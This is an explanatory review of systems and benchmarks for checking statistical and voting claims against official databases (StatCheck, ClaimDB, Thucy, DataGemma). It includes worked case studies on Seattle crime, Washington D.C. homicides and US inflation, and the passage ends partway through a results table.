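Most political statements will never have a published fact-check. PolitiFact published about 25,000 ratings between 2007 and October 2024, or four a day. For *VeriTaS*, Rothermel and colleagues collected fact-checks that carry ClaimReview, a tag that lets software read the claim and the rating on a web page. They found about 335,000 from professional organisations between January 2016 and March 2026, in dozens of languages, an average of 90 a day worldwide.

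The supply of fact-checks has stopped growing. Duke University's Reporters' Lab counted 439 fact-checking organisations in 2024, after years of expansion had levelled off. In January 2025 Meta, which had paid PolitiFact and other fact-checkers to review posts on Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end the programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. According to Rothermel and colleagues, the number of fact-checks published worldwide with ClaimReview tags rose until the first quarter of 2025 and has fallen since. The timing fits the loss of Meta's money, but Google may also have contributed. In mid-2025 it stopped showing these tags in its search results, which gave publishers less reason to add them, so the number of articles may have fallen less than the number of tags. Untagged articles are still harder for a retrieval system to collect, and a collection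 that receives fewer new entries becomes less useful for checking current claims.

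## How is a claim checked against an official database?

Many claims that no fact-checker has examined are about things governments measure, such as inflation, crime or school enrolment. In August 2025 President Trump said that Washington had 41 homicides per 100,000 people, and that this was the highest rate anyone could find in the world. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) includes this as an example of a claim that official data can test, because the city's police publish a file of crime incidents. The file lists incidents, not rates, so a checker has to count the homicides and divide by a population figure from another source. Official databases are primary sources and cover far more than fact-checkers have time to examine, but a system usually has to calculate the answer instead of finding it in a sentence.

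### StatCheck

*Fact-checking Multidimensional Statistic Claims in French* (Balalau, Ebel and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool called StatCheck. Fact-checkers at the French public broadcaster Radio France built it with computer scientists at Inria, a French research institute, and were already using it in 2022. StatCheck follows social media accounts that the journalists select, picks out posts that make statistical claims, and searches two official collections for matching figures. The collection from INSEE, the French statistics institute, contained about 60,000 spreadsheets and 59,000 web tables. The collection from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, contained 6,803 tables with 415 million lines in total, including 37 million in the longest table.

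Suppose a journalist searches for middle-school pupils in Île-de-France, the region around Paris, in 2020. StatCheck compares the search words with the titles, comments and headers of every table. Its index also lists the 50 words closest in meaning to each word in a table, so "pupils" can match "students". A separate list records which places lie inside others, so the tool can also offer figures for Paris and Essonne, two departments within the region. It keeps the 20 best-matching tables and looks for the cells where the matching rows and columns cross. The researchers also tried BM25, which did worse because it handles synonyms poorly. *STaR* (Balalau, Ebel and colleagues, 2024) later improved the search by treating place and time separately from the rest of the query.

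StatCheck gives no verdict. The journalists wanted to judge each claim themselves, because a 5% gap between a politician's figure and the official one may be negligible or may reflect a serious attempt to mislead, depending on the context. They also required a link to each figure on the site that first published it. The journalist supplies the reasoning in the fact-check, and readers can follow the link to find the number.

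### Why a model has to query the data

StatCheck looks up figures that a table already contains, but many claims also need a calculation. Checking that unemployment is at its highest for ten years means comparing 120 monthly figures, and a claim about crime may involve millions of records. A language model could try to do the calculation by reading the whole table in its prompt. Most earlier benchmarks used tables small enough for that, but official databases are too large. Those in ClaimDB average 4.6 million records per claim, which is about 110 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) when written out as text. Google's long-context models could take in one or two million.

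Models can misread small tables too. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by having them write statements about tables of only 15 rows, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, referred only to things that were in the tables, but just 48.7% of its statements were true. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, was right more than 90% of the time. To check each statement, the researchers had a model write a short Python program and ran it on the table. Such a program counts the rows exactly, however many there are, and a reader can rerun it.

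A database query is a short program, written in a language called SQL, that selects, counts or compares records. To check a claim, a system finds the right table, identifies what its columns mean, writes a query, runs it and compares the result with the claim.

### From a claim to a query

Take again the invented claim that unemployment has doubled since the election of June 2024. The system first searches the statistics office's catalogue and finds a table of monthly labour figures. A few of its rows, also invented, look like this:

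| measure | age | adj | period | value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR | A16 | SA | 2024-06 | 4.1 |
| UR | A16 | SA | 2026-02 | 5.3 |
| UR | Y1624 | SA | 2026-02 | 8.4 |
| UN | A16 | SA | 2026-02 | 1840 |

To use the table, the model needs the office's documentation. UR is the unemployment rate and UN is the number of unemployed people in thousands. A16 covers everyone aged 16 and over, Y1624 covers people aged 16 to 24, and SA means seasonally adjusted. With these definitions in its prompt, the model can write the query:

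```sql
SELECT period, value
FROM labour_monthly
WHERE measure = 'UR'
  AND age = 'A16'
  AND adj = 'SA'
  AND period IN ('2024-06', '2026-02');
```

The first two lines name the columns to show and the table to take them from. The rest are conditions that a row must meet. The database returns two rows, with the values 4.1 and 5.3, and the model compares them as before.

A query can run without errors and still return the wrong data for the claim. Without the condition on age, this query would also return the youth rate, which a model might again mistakenly compare with the rate for all adults. A reader who knows SQL can spot the missing condition, so it helps to publish the query with the verdict, as Theologitis and Suciu (2025) do in their system *Thucy*.

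Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test of these steps in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*. They used 2,241 tables from Statistics Netherlands, about half in English and half in Dutch. A program generated queries, GPT-4.1 drafted a question for each, and four Statistics Netherlands experts corrected or rejected the results.

Finding the right tables was hard. A version of BM25 placed all the tables a question needed among its top five results for only 33% of the English questions and 13% of the Dutch ones. A dense retriever trained on other questions about the same catalogue did so for 65% and 56%. Many tables are nearly identical apart from the year they cover, and their descriptions share a lot of standard text.

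The codes also cause difficulties. One question is about "small" Roman Catholic primary schools, and the correct query contains the code A041906, which stands for schools with fewer than 101 pupils. Whoever writes the query has to decide what "small" means. Similar labels can have different definitions. Lageweg and colleagues point out that biomass may count as green energy in one table but not in another.

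The table below gives F1 scores comparing the numbers each model's queries returned with the expected numbers. For the first two columns of scores, the researchers supplied the right tables, and for the last two, the model worked from the retriever's top five tables.

| Model | Tables supplied, English | Tables supplied, Dutch | Tables retrieved, English | Tables retrieved, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
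| GPT-6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Sol selected exactly the right data for 70% of the questions when it was given the right tables. Lageweg and colleagues also report that no model got more than 16% of its answers fully correct, but that figure is misleading for fact-checking because it depends on the layout of the output. In each run, between 17% and 53% of the queries selected the right data and returned the right numbers but still failed, typically because the result had different columns from the reference answer, which would not matter to a fact-checker. The models also worked from a single prompt, whereas a model that can run a query, look at the result and try again might correct its mistakes.

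Even when the query is right, the model can misreport its result. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes research reports from databases. One of its developers checked a small sample by hand, 50 numerical statements from 18 reports. The query answered the question in 47 cases and the other three were unclear, but five of the 50 statements misreported the query's result. A reader can easily catch such errors if the report shows the returned table next to the sentence.

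### Claims generated from OECD tables

In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) tested claims rather than the questions Lageweg and colleagues used. They needed far more claims than they could collect from real politicians, so they generated them from 434 tables from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes comparable statistics on its mostly rich member countries and some others. A program searched the tables, which average about 597,000 rows, for six types of noteworthy facts, and a language model turned each fact into a sentence.

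| Claim type | What the claim states |
|---|---|
| Top-K | A country ranks among the top or bottom few in a given year (five if there are data for more than 50 countries, otherwise three) |
| Constant change | A figure has risen or fallen every year for at least eight years |
| Historical extreme | A figure is the highest or lowest for at least ten years |
| Change in rank | A country has moved from one rank to another between two years |
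| Change over time | A figure has gone from one value to another between two years |
| Have-trait | A country had a certain value in a certain year |

This produced 78,503 claims, about 47,000 in English and roughly 10,000 each in Chinese, Spanish and Hindi. Two language models first compared each claim with its data and discarded any that either model doubted. Native speakers then reviewed 317 claims and rated about 90% of the English, Chinese and Spanish ones as good, but only 66% of the Hindi ones. The Hindi rating was lower partly because of a wording problem that the researchers later decided was acceptable. The researchers created false claims by altering true ones. For example, they multiplied a value by 0.5 or 2, shifted a rank or a date, or changed "increased" to "decreased".

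A model that had memorised the OECD's figures could pass the test without using the database. The researchers therefore hid the number in each have-trait claim and asked a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to fill it in. It gave the exact value for 2% of the claims and came within a factor of two for 36%. Asked whether complete claims were true, it answered "false" 89% of the time. The model evidently had a rough idea of many quantities but couldn't verify a particular figure from memory, though a larger model might remember more.

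The researchers also built a baseline system around the same small model. It splits a claim into parts and uses embeddings to find the closest table for each part. The model then receives the table's description, its column names and up to 20 values from each column, and writes a query. If the query fails to run, it can try up to three times. Finally, it labels each part true, false or not enough information, and combines the labels.

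On the claims that people had reviewed, the baseline was right 15.5% of the time. Giving it the correct table raised accuracy to 36.0%, and leaving out claims that the reviewers had marked as bad raised it to 42.7%. TabSQLify, an existing system designed for smaller tables, reached only 6.4% even with the correct table. These scores are worse than guessing, since every claim is either true or false. One reason is that the baseline answered "not enough information" in 53% of its predictions, which was always wrong in this test.

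Devasier and colleagues then measured how often each kind of verdict rested on the right evidence. The system had split the claims into parts, and the figures are for those parts.

| Predicted verdict | Right table | Right data |
|---|---|---|
| True | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| False | 36.8% | 21.0% |
| Not enough information | 21.3% | 10.4% |
| All | 32.2% | 18.3% |

Nearly four in five "false" verdicts were based on the wrong data. A number from the wrong data will almost always differ from the one in the claim, and so appear to refute it. It will rarely match by chance, which probably explains why "true" verdicts had better evidence. Readers therefore have more reason to doubt a database refutation than a confirmation, and it helps to check first whether the figure measures the same thing as the claim.

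The researchers conclude that finding the evidence is the main bottleneck, and the results in the table support this. But even with the right data table, the system got almost two-thirds of the claims wrong. Some of those errors came from selecting the wrong rows, and some perhaps came from misjudging the right ones. A test that supplied the right rows would separate these two causes. GPT-6 Sol's results on the Dutch tables suggest that a newer model would select the data much more reliably, though the questions in that test were different.

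### ClaimDB and claims that data cannot decide

In ClaimDB, Theologitis and colleagues gave models the right database for each claim and let them explore it. The 53,368 claims draw on 80 databases, which cover subjects from crime to basketball and have 11 tables on average. The researchers started from an existing collection of human-written questions and SQL queries. They kept queries that combine many records, for example by averaging or ranking them, and ran them to get the correct answers. GPT-5 then wrote claims that the answers supported or contradicted. Three models from other companies reviewed the claims, and the researchers discarded the roughly 14% that at least one model objected to.

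GPT-5 also wrote three kinds of claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the database. The examples come from a database of California schools.

- **Out-of-schema claims** concern something the database doesn't record. One states that most families in the town of Hyampom teach their children at home, but the database has no information on homeschooling.
- **Counterfactual claims** describe what would have happened under other circumstances, such as how a town's enrolment would rank if it had opened another school.
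- **Subjective claims** express a judgement, such as which town offers the most nurturing place to learn.

A subjective claim is an opinion, so a complete fact-checking system should discard it before querying the database. Political candidates often make counterfactual claims about what would have happened under their opponents, but a table of past figures can't show whether these are true. Out-of-schema claims, which concern data the database doesn't hold, are probably the most dangerous for a checker, because a large database often contains something similar enough that a model may use it to answer.

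The researchers tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims, one-third of them undecidable. Each model could run up to 20 SQL queries, reading the results before writing more. Seventeen of the models scored below 55%. The table shows some of the results, including two measures of abstention: how many of the undecidable claims the model recognised, and how many of its "not enough information" answers were correct.

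| Model | Accuracy | Undecidable claims recognised | Abstentions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 77.7% | 96.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 68.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 67.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.0% | 86.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 94.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5% | 10.7% | 67.9% |

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were nearly always right when they abstained, but they gave a definite verdict on 22% and 32%, respectively, of the claims that could not be decided from the data. Qwen3 8B had the opposite fault. It recognised almost all of these claims, but more than half of its abstentions were on claims that could be decided. Theologitis and colleagues treat both faults as serious. For a system that publishes its verdicts, deciding too readily does more harm, because an unfounded "refuted" misleads readers, whereas an unnecessary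 "not enough information" only leaves them uninformed.

Few of the stronger models' errors came from broken SQL. GPT-5 mini's queries ran successfully 93% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 99% of the time, and failed queries were equally common before right and wrong verdicts. The models more often erred in deciding what to calculate. Models also did badly in long sessions. The best models typically ran four to eight queries, and one careless query could return hundreds of thousands of tokens, which made it harder for a model to keep track of its work.

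GPT-5 mini scored 82.7% with access to the database but only 36.7% without it, barely better than guessing among three labels, so its higher score depended on the data it retrieved. Larger models might score higher still, because the test included only small, cheap commercial models and open models with fewer than 70 billion parameters.

### Data Commons and DataGemma

A different approach is to combine data from many agencies in advance, so that a model can retrieve a figure with a query in plain English. Google's Data Commons does this with statistics from the United Nations, census bureaus, health ministries and other bodies. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowing When to Ask* that it contains more than 250 billion data points, which Google has converted to a common format. They also trained a set of Google's small Gemma models, called DataGemma, to use Data Commons,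 and tested two methods on 101 questions they had written themselves.

In the first method, retrieval-interleaved generation, the model answers as usual but adds a question for Data Commons next to each statistic. After a figure for renewable energy, for example, it might add "What share of the world's energy was renewable in 2021?" A separate program identifies the variable, the place and the type of question, and fits them into one of a fixed set of query templates. The user sees the official figure and its source beside the model's own figure. When Data Commons returned a figure, it was correct about 58% of the time, compared with 5% for the smaller model's own figures and 17% for the larger one's. In most of the errors, the system returned a related statistic instead of the correct one, often because the correct one was unavailable.

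The second method is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation with tables. A DataGemma model breaks the user's question into simpler ones, Data Commons returns a table for each, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answers from the tables. Gemini copied numbers from the tables with 99% accuracy, but only 72% to 76% of its conclusions were correct. Some conclusions were wrong, such as a list of the top five countries with one missing. Others went beyond the data, such as inferring that a place with a median age of 35 has many young professionals. A reader who checked only the quoted numbers would have missed these errors.

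Coverage was a bigger limitation than accuracy. Only 24 to 29 of the 101 answers used any statistics from Data Commons. Sometimes the model generated the wrong query, and sometimes Data Commons lacked the data, which a better language model would not fix. Data Commons had over 180,000 variables for the United States but far fewer for other rich countries and fewer still for the rest of the world, and it had little data on states or districts outside the US.

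Since 2024 developers have moved from fixed templates to letting models choose their own queries. Devasier and colleagues criticise the DataGemma work for not using SQL, which is more flexible and which language models have had far more practice with. The models in the ClaimDB test reached their databases through a toolkit that Google released for this purpose in 2025. That September, Google also released a server that lets AI agents search Data Commons directly. DataGemma's accuracy figures describe an early system built on small models, but the difference between copying a number and drawing a conclusion from it applies to newer systems too.

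### Generated claims and real political speech

Generated claims have one advantage over PolitiFact's archive as a test: a system can't score well by finding a published fact-check, because none exists. They are also easy to produce by the thousand. But each is generated from an existing table, whereas a fact-checker given a claim has to find out whether a suitable table exists. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) points out that tests of database querying assume the evidence is in a database chosen beforehand.

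To measure how often official data can settle claims in real posts, StatCheck's developers took 1,595 random tweets from the accounts they followed. They found that 59 made a verifiable numerical claim, and INSEE's data could settle only 16 of those, or 27%. The sample is small and the figure leaves out Eurostat, so it is a rough guide to one country's data. It suggests that even a system that wrote perfect queries to a large national database would have to abstain on most numerical claims. Devasier's team had similar trouble with an earlier system, for which they found only about 70 real claims that OECD data could check.

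Generated claims are also clearer than political ones. A sentence made from an OECD table names the country, the year and the measure. A politician who says "crime is out of control" or "wages are falling" leaves out some or all of these, and the checker has to supply them. Devasier and colleagues left out claims about ratios because a program could not easily pick interesting and unambiguous examples, but politicians often speak in ratios, such as one child in five or twice as many as before. The false claims are also artificial, with clear errors such as a doubled number, while a politician can mislead with a correct number by choosing a convenient starting year.

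Real claims also often need several databases. Theologitis and colleagues cite President Biden's August 2023 statement that US inflation was close to 3% and the lowest among the world's leading economies, and suggest checking it against the price tables of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A checker can confirm the 3% from those tables. To test the comparison, the checker would also need inflation figures for the other countries, preferably calculated the same way, and would have to decide which economies count as leading. Trump's statement about Washington's homicide rate raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it compares the city with everywhere else in the world.

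## Why can one official dataset support opposite verdicts?

A database gives an exact answer to a query, but to write the query, a checker has to decide details that a politician's claim usually leaves open, such as which streets count as downtown. Two careful checkers can make different choices and reach opposite verdicts from the same dataset. This happened in late 2025 when Theologitis and Suciu tried Thucy, their system that publishes its queries, on claims about crime in Seattle.

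### How Thucy works

Thucy consists of four agents, which are language models that can use software tools and choose their next step. The Verifier receives the claim and plans the check. It first gets a one-paragraph summary of the available databases from the Data Expert, then gets the relevant tables and columns from the Schema Expert. The SQL Expert writes and runs queries until it finds an answer, then returns the answer and the queries that support it. The Verifier can repeat these steps as needed. It never reads the databases itself, so long lists of columns and failed queries don't fill its prompt. It then chooses Verified, Partly Verified, Partly Inaccurate or Inaccurate, and writes a report that includes the queries.

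On TabFact, a standard test made of claims about Wikipedia tables, Thucy labelled 94.3% of about 2,000 claims correctly, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier system. Thucy used GPT-5 as the Verifier and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the other three agents. Checking a TabFact claim cost about 5 cents, while checking a claim about a large, untidy database cost about 20 cents. But every TabFact claim comes with the single small table that decides it, so the score shows little about how well Thucy finds the right data or interprets a vague claim. Theologitis and Suciu acknowledge this limitation, which ClaimDB later partly addressed.

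### Did crime fall in Seattle in 2024?

In April 2025, Seattle City Attorney Ann Davison wrote in her office's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that property crime and violent crime had both fallen in the city in 2024. Theologitis and Suciu loaded the police department's public crime file, which has about 1.5 million rows going back to 2008, and gave Davison's claim to Thucy, which counted the incidents by year and category.

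| Category | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime | 40,951 | 41,220 | +269 (0.7%) |
| Violent crime | 5,435 | 5,477 | +42 (0.8%) |

Thucy's verdict was "Inaccurate". The researchers ran the query themselves and found the same numbers on the police department's online dashboard. Davison was wrong according to these figures, but the differences are so small that another reasonable way of counting could reverse them.

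One such choice is which date to use. Thucy's query assigned each incident to the year in which it happened, but the file also records when the police received the report. A burglary committed on 30 December 2023 and reported on 2 January 2024 belongs to 2023 by the first date and to 2024 by the second. Switching to the report date would not affect the comparison if the same number of incidents were reported a year late at each New Year, but if those numbers differed by a few dozen, the switch could eliminate a gap of 42. Theologitis and Suciu give only the count by date of offence.

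Later revisions could matter more. Axios' *Early 2025 data shows crime dropping in Seattle* (2025) took its 2024 figures from the dashboard in the month of Davison's report, when the dashboard showed 5,394 violent crimes. By August the figure was 5,408, according to Dailyfly's *Seattle Ranks Fourth in National Crime Report, Officials Emphasize Improvements*, and Thucy's later copy of the data had 5,477. The 2024 count had grown by 83, about twice the gap that decided the verdict. Some of the growth may come from different dashboard settings, since the dashboard matches Thucy's count only with all precincts selected. However, according to the Seattle Police Department's *SPD Crime Data* (2024) page, the department releases only finalised reports, and classifications can change during an investigation. Davison's letter links to the dashboard, which may have shown a fall when she wrote. Checking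 this would require the 2023 count from the same day.

The Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs' *Crime in Washington 2024 Annual Report* states that its figures are a snapshot from 16 April 2025 and that the statistics in the reporting system are not fixed. A system like Thucy should also date its data, and preferably save its copy of the file, because a reader who runs the same query a few months later may get different numbers.

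The verdict also changes if the checker adjusts for population. OpenCrime's *Seattle, Washington Crime Rate*, a page that republishes FBI data, lists the city's population as 753,786 in 2023 and 760,058 in 2024, a rise of 0.8%. With these populations, Thucy's counts give 721.0 violent crimes per 100,000 people in 2023 and 720.6 in 2024, and 5,432.7 property crimes per 100,000 in 2023 and 5,423.3 in 2024. Both rates fell even though both counts rose. The FBI's own crime counts, which use somewhat different categories, show the same reversal. Davison doesn't mention rates in her sentence, but she refers to "lower crime rates" later in the letter. The population figures are estimates, though, and the same page shows Seattle losing 58,000 residents between 2021 and 2022, which is hard to believe. An error of a fraction of a percent would be enough to reverse the result again.

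Random variation is also larger than the changes in the table. If crimes happened independently and the underlying risk stayed constant, the difference between two yearly counts $N_1$ and $N_2$ would have a standard deviation, or typical size, of about

$$\sqrt{N_1+N_2}$$

This is 104 for violent crime and 287 for property crime, so both rises are within the normal range. Real crimes come in clusters, which makes the counts vary even more. The figures therefore give no reason to think Seattle became safer or more dangerous.

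Counts of individual crimes changed much more than the totals. According to Axios' *Violent crime drops again in Washington state* (2025), the state's figures show that murders in Seattle fell 23.5% to 52 in 2024 and vehicle thefts fell nearly 20%. If Davison had named those two crimes, she would have been right by a wide margin. A checker could still find a different number of killings, because the Seattle Police Department's *Seattle City Council Public Safety Committee Briefing* (2025) counts 58 homicide victims for 2024.

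The verdict that holds up best across these alternatives is that crime was about level, so the data do not support the reduction Davison announced. None of Thucy's four labels means this. "Inaccurate" is defensible, but a reader who saw only the label might think crime had clearly risen.

### Where is downtown Seattle?

The second claim came from MyNorthwest's *Violent crime plummets 36% in downtown Seattle, lowest since 2017* (2025), which compared June to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. Thucy checked the article's main sentence, first defining "downtown" as the neighbourhoods of Belltown, Downtown Commercial and Pioneer Square, then adding the Chinatown-International District. It found a modest rise or a slight fall, depending on the definition, and labelled the claim Inaccurate.

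To see whether another definition would produce the 36%, Theologitis and Suciu edited the queries to count violent crimes within a given distance of Seattle's Central Library.

| Distance from the library | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 km | 30 | 37 | +23% |
| Under 0.7 km | 112 | 87 | −22% |
| Under 1.0 km | 178 | 146 | −18% |
| Under 1.5 km | 302 | 289 | −4% |

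Moving the boundary out by 200 metres turns a large rise into a large fall. The researchers then traced the figure to the Downtown Seattle Association's *Downtown Revitalization Dashboard* (2025), a business group's monthly bulletin, which placed the decline in "police's M sectors (the downtown core)". Given this wording, Thucy selected incidents by police sector and counted 105 in the summer of 2024 and 67 in the summer of 2025, a fall of 36.2%. Its verdict was now Verified. The police dashboard shows the same numbers.

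Sector M is the right area for checking the association's claim because the association named it. Choosing it because it produces 36% would not be justified, since anyone who tries enough circles and combinations of neighbourhoods can find a "downtown" that fits almost any percentage.

Another fault in Thucy's first answer was that it used a neighbourhood column with about half its values missing, which Thucy had not detected. The researchers found this because the published query showed which column Thucy had used. If Thucy had given only its verdict and a list of neighbourhoods, they would have had much less information to find the problem.

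Missing values can distort a trend as well as lower the counts. In an invented example, violent incidents fell from 200 one summer to 140 the next, and the police recorded a neighbourhood for 40% of them in the first summer and 60% in the second. A query that leaves out incidents with no recorded neighbourhood would find 80 and then 84, so a 30% fall would look like a 5% rise. A system can guard against this by reporting, for each period, the share of blank cells in every column it filters on.

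The news article was still misleading, because most readers would take "downtown Seattle" to mean more than one police sector. Figures published by the association and the city show how much the choice of area and months matters.

| Area | Period in 2025 | Change in violent crime from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sector M | July | −51% |
| Sector M | June to August | −36% |
| Sector M | Whole year | −14% |
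| Downtown | January to August | −8% |
| Downtown | Whole year | About level |
| Belltown | Whole year | +24% |

The January-to-August figure comes from *GNDT October 1* (2025), a newsletter from the Seattle Office of Economic Development, and the full-year figures come from the Downtown Seattle Association's *2025 at a Glance*. The association's totals imply that sector M had only about a fifth of downtown's violent crime in 2025, so even a steep fall there had little effect on the downtown total.

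By January the claim had changed again. Seattle Office of Economic Development's *GNDT December 31* stated that "Violent crime Downtown dropped by 36% in 2025" and linked to the MyNorthwest article. The article had already omitted the police sector, and the newsletter also omitted the months the figure covered. The association's annual figures contradict this version for both downtown and sector M. A system that relied on the news article might well have confirmed the claim, since the percentage, place and year all seem to match.

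### Homicides in Washington, D.C.

The Seattle checks depended on the choice of place, period, category and denominator, and on whether to use the date of the offence or of the report. Thucy used the offence date in the first check but the report date when it verified the second claim. A claim that ranks places also needs a comparison group. On 11 August 2025, President Trump said that Washington's homicide rate was 41 per 100,000 and the highest in the world. Checking that statement involves most of these choices.

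The choice of period matters most. Ramirez Uribe (2025) reports in *How does Washington, D.C.'s homicide rate compare with other countries?* that Trump's chart used 2023 data. Published rates for that year are about 39 homicides per 100,000 people, slightly below his figure.

| Year | Homicides | Rate per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 482 | 80.6 |
| 2023 | 274 | About 39 |
| 2024 | 187 | About 27 |

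The rate for the latest full year was therefore about a third lower than the one Trump presented as current, and homicides were still falling. Ramirez Uribe found 99 homicides so far in 2025, compared with 112 at the same point in 2024. The order Trump signed that day to take control of the city's police gave a rate of 27.54 for 2024, as quoted in DW's *Fact check* (2025).

*Trump Distorts Violent Crime Statistics in Ordering Takeover and Troops to D.C.* (2025), an article by FactCheck.org, shows how the choice of comparison cities can affect a verdict. Trump said that cities such as Baghdad, Bogotá, Lima and Mexico City had lower crime rates than Washington, D.C. But in a study of 24 American cities in 2024, St. Louis, New Orleans and Detroit had higher rates than Washington. Jeff Asher, a crime analyst quoted in the article, advises against ranking cities, especially against foreign ones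 with many times Washington's population. Some cities have large suburbs inside their official borders, which lowers their rates. Police chiefs in Washington state add that commuters, shoppers and tourists affect a place's crime figures, and a rate per resident leaves them out of the denominator.

Categories matter more for violent crime in general. The city's police reported a 26% fall in violent crime for 2025 up to the day of Trump's statement. Asher thinks the department's figures overstate the recent decline because they use different categories from the ones it reports to the FBI, though he agrees that violence was falling.

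None of these choices makes the claim true. A checker who uses 2023 can call the figure of 41 roughly right, but PolitiFact found that Washington's rate was not the world's highest that year either, and rated the whole statement False. Unlike the verdict on Seattle's crime totals, this one doesn't depend on a difference of less than 1%.

### Inflation in leading economies

The verdict on President Biden's August 2023 statement that US inflation was "now down close to 3%, the lowest among the world's leading economies" depends much more on the comparison group. Jacobson (2023), in *Joe Biden is mostly right that the US inflation rate is the lowest*, checked it for PolitiFact using the OECD's database of consumer prices. US prices had risen 3.2% in the year to July. The next-lowest rate he found in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, was Canada's 3.3%, followed by France's 4.3%.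 He left out Japan, which is also in the G7, because its current figure was not available.

| Comparison group | Period | Countries with lower inflation than the US |
|---|---|---|
| G7 without Japan | February to June 2023 | Canada |
| G7 without Japan | July 2023 | None |
| OECD | Latest data in August 2023 | Denmark, Greece, Portugal, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland |
| OECD | December 2023 | Canada, Denmark, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, South Korea |

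A system that took "leading economies" to mean the G7 would support Biden's claim that the US had the lowest inflation among them, while one that ranked every country in the OECD table would refute it. The G7 is the more natural reading, since few people would count Greece or Portugal among the world's leading economies. Even then, Biden was right by only a tenth of a percentage point and would have been wrong a month earlier. Countries also calculate inflation slightly differently, which could matter with so small a margin, but the US still had the lowest rate in the G7 on White House figures that tried to adjust for this.

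PolitiFact's rating of Mostly True seems fair, but the explanation is more useful than the label because it names both groups and the countries with lower inflation. Biden later said that US inflation was the lowest in the world. This claim covers every country, so it can't be defended by choosing a favourable comparison group, and PolitiFact used the December figures in the table to show that it was wrong.

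### Cherry-picking

A claim that uses selectively chosen figures can mislead even if they are all correct. Biden's *Statement on the Bureau of Labor Statistics Consumer Price Index Report* (2023) said that annual inflation had fallen by around two-thirds since the previous summer. This was true, because the rate had dropped from about 9% to about 3%. But the comparison starts at the peak, and the rate was still higher than before the surge.

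Some listeners may also have taken the statement to mean that prices had come down. If prices rise 9% in one year and 3% in the next, inflation has fallen, but prices are about 12% higher than at the start (1.09 × 1.03 ≈ 1.12). Jacobson's *Under Joe Biden, is inflation coming down or are prices much higher?* answers "Both". A politician from either party can therefore pick a true statistic from the same price index.

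Trump used the same technique on crime when he chose 2023, the year in which homicides peaked. Axios' *Trump's D.C. crime claims don't match the data* (2025) notes that homicides in Washington were down 12% from the previous year but higher than a decade earlier, so a critic who quoted only the first comparison would also omit an important fact.

Very short periods are especially easy to exploit. Two weeks after taking over Washington's police, Trump said the city had recently gone without killings, when before it "always" had a murder a week. Sherman (2025), in *Trump said Washington, DC, 'always' has 'a murder a week.' That's wrong*, found that the city had gone more than two weeks without a homicide in February and March, months before the takeover. A week without a killing in August was therefore weak evidence that the takeover had worked.

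A system that checks only the number in the claim will label a cherry-picked statement "supported". AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking fits better, but the system can apply it only if it looks at figures the speaker left out. It could run the same query for the surrounding years, neighbouring areas and usual comparison groups, and show the claimed figure among the results. At Thucy's prices, this would be cheap. If the verdict stays the same across these results, as it does for Trump's world ranking, the system can state it firmly. If the verdict changes, the system should report which choice of year, area or comparison group changes it.

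The checker can cherry-pick too, by trying definitions until one produces the desired verdict. To prevent this, it should choose its definitions before running the queries. It can start with any definitions the speaker or original source gave, as the Downtown Seattle Association did with sector M. If there are none, it can use the ordinary meaning of the words and the statistical agency's standard categories, and list the alternatives it tried.

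## How are claims about votes, laws and government reports checked?

A roll call lists how each member of a parliament voted, so reading one involves few of the choices about definitions that can reverse a verdict on crime or inflation. Matching the vote to a claim is harder, because a politician may say that a rival "voted against the troops" while the record reads "S. 1071, on passage: nay". Laws and official reports are harder still, because a checker has to find the right passage among hundreds of pages, interpret it, and know whether another passage changes its meaning.

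### From a sentence to a roll call

In *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics*, Devasier, Mediratta and colleagues (2025) tested a method for checking real claims about votes in the US Congress. The method uses semantic frames, each of which describes a type of situation and the roles in it. In the Vote frame, an Agent votes on an Issue and may take a Position for or against it. In "Marco Rubio voted against the bipartisan Violence Against Women Act", the Agent is Rubio and the Issue is the act. The researchers trained a small language model to mark these roles, and it marked 89% correctly, compared with 62% for GPT-4o mini.

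The system then takes four steps:

1. It matches the Agent to a member of Congress, using lists of nicknames ("Sleepy Joe") and preferred names. If two members fit, it picks the more recent one.
2. It compares an embedding of the Issue with embeddings of 342,466 bills and keeps the ten closest.
3. It looks up the member's vote on each bill, and a language model reads the bill's summary to decide whether the vote supports the claim, refutes it or has no bearing on it. Yea or nay is not enough, because a yea on an abortion ban supports the claim that someone "voted against allowing abortions".
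4. A language model weighs these results and chooses one of five PolitiFact labels.

The researchers tried the same approach, with different frames, on claims that OECD statistics could check. For "Japan has the 2nd highest life expectancy", the frame describes a ranking, and the system searches for tables using "life expectancy" instead of the whole sentence. GPT-4o then writes a Python program to query the five closest tables. All the test claims came from PolitiFact.

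| | Votes | OECD statistics |
|---|---|---|
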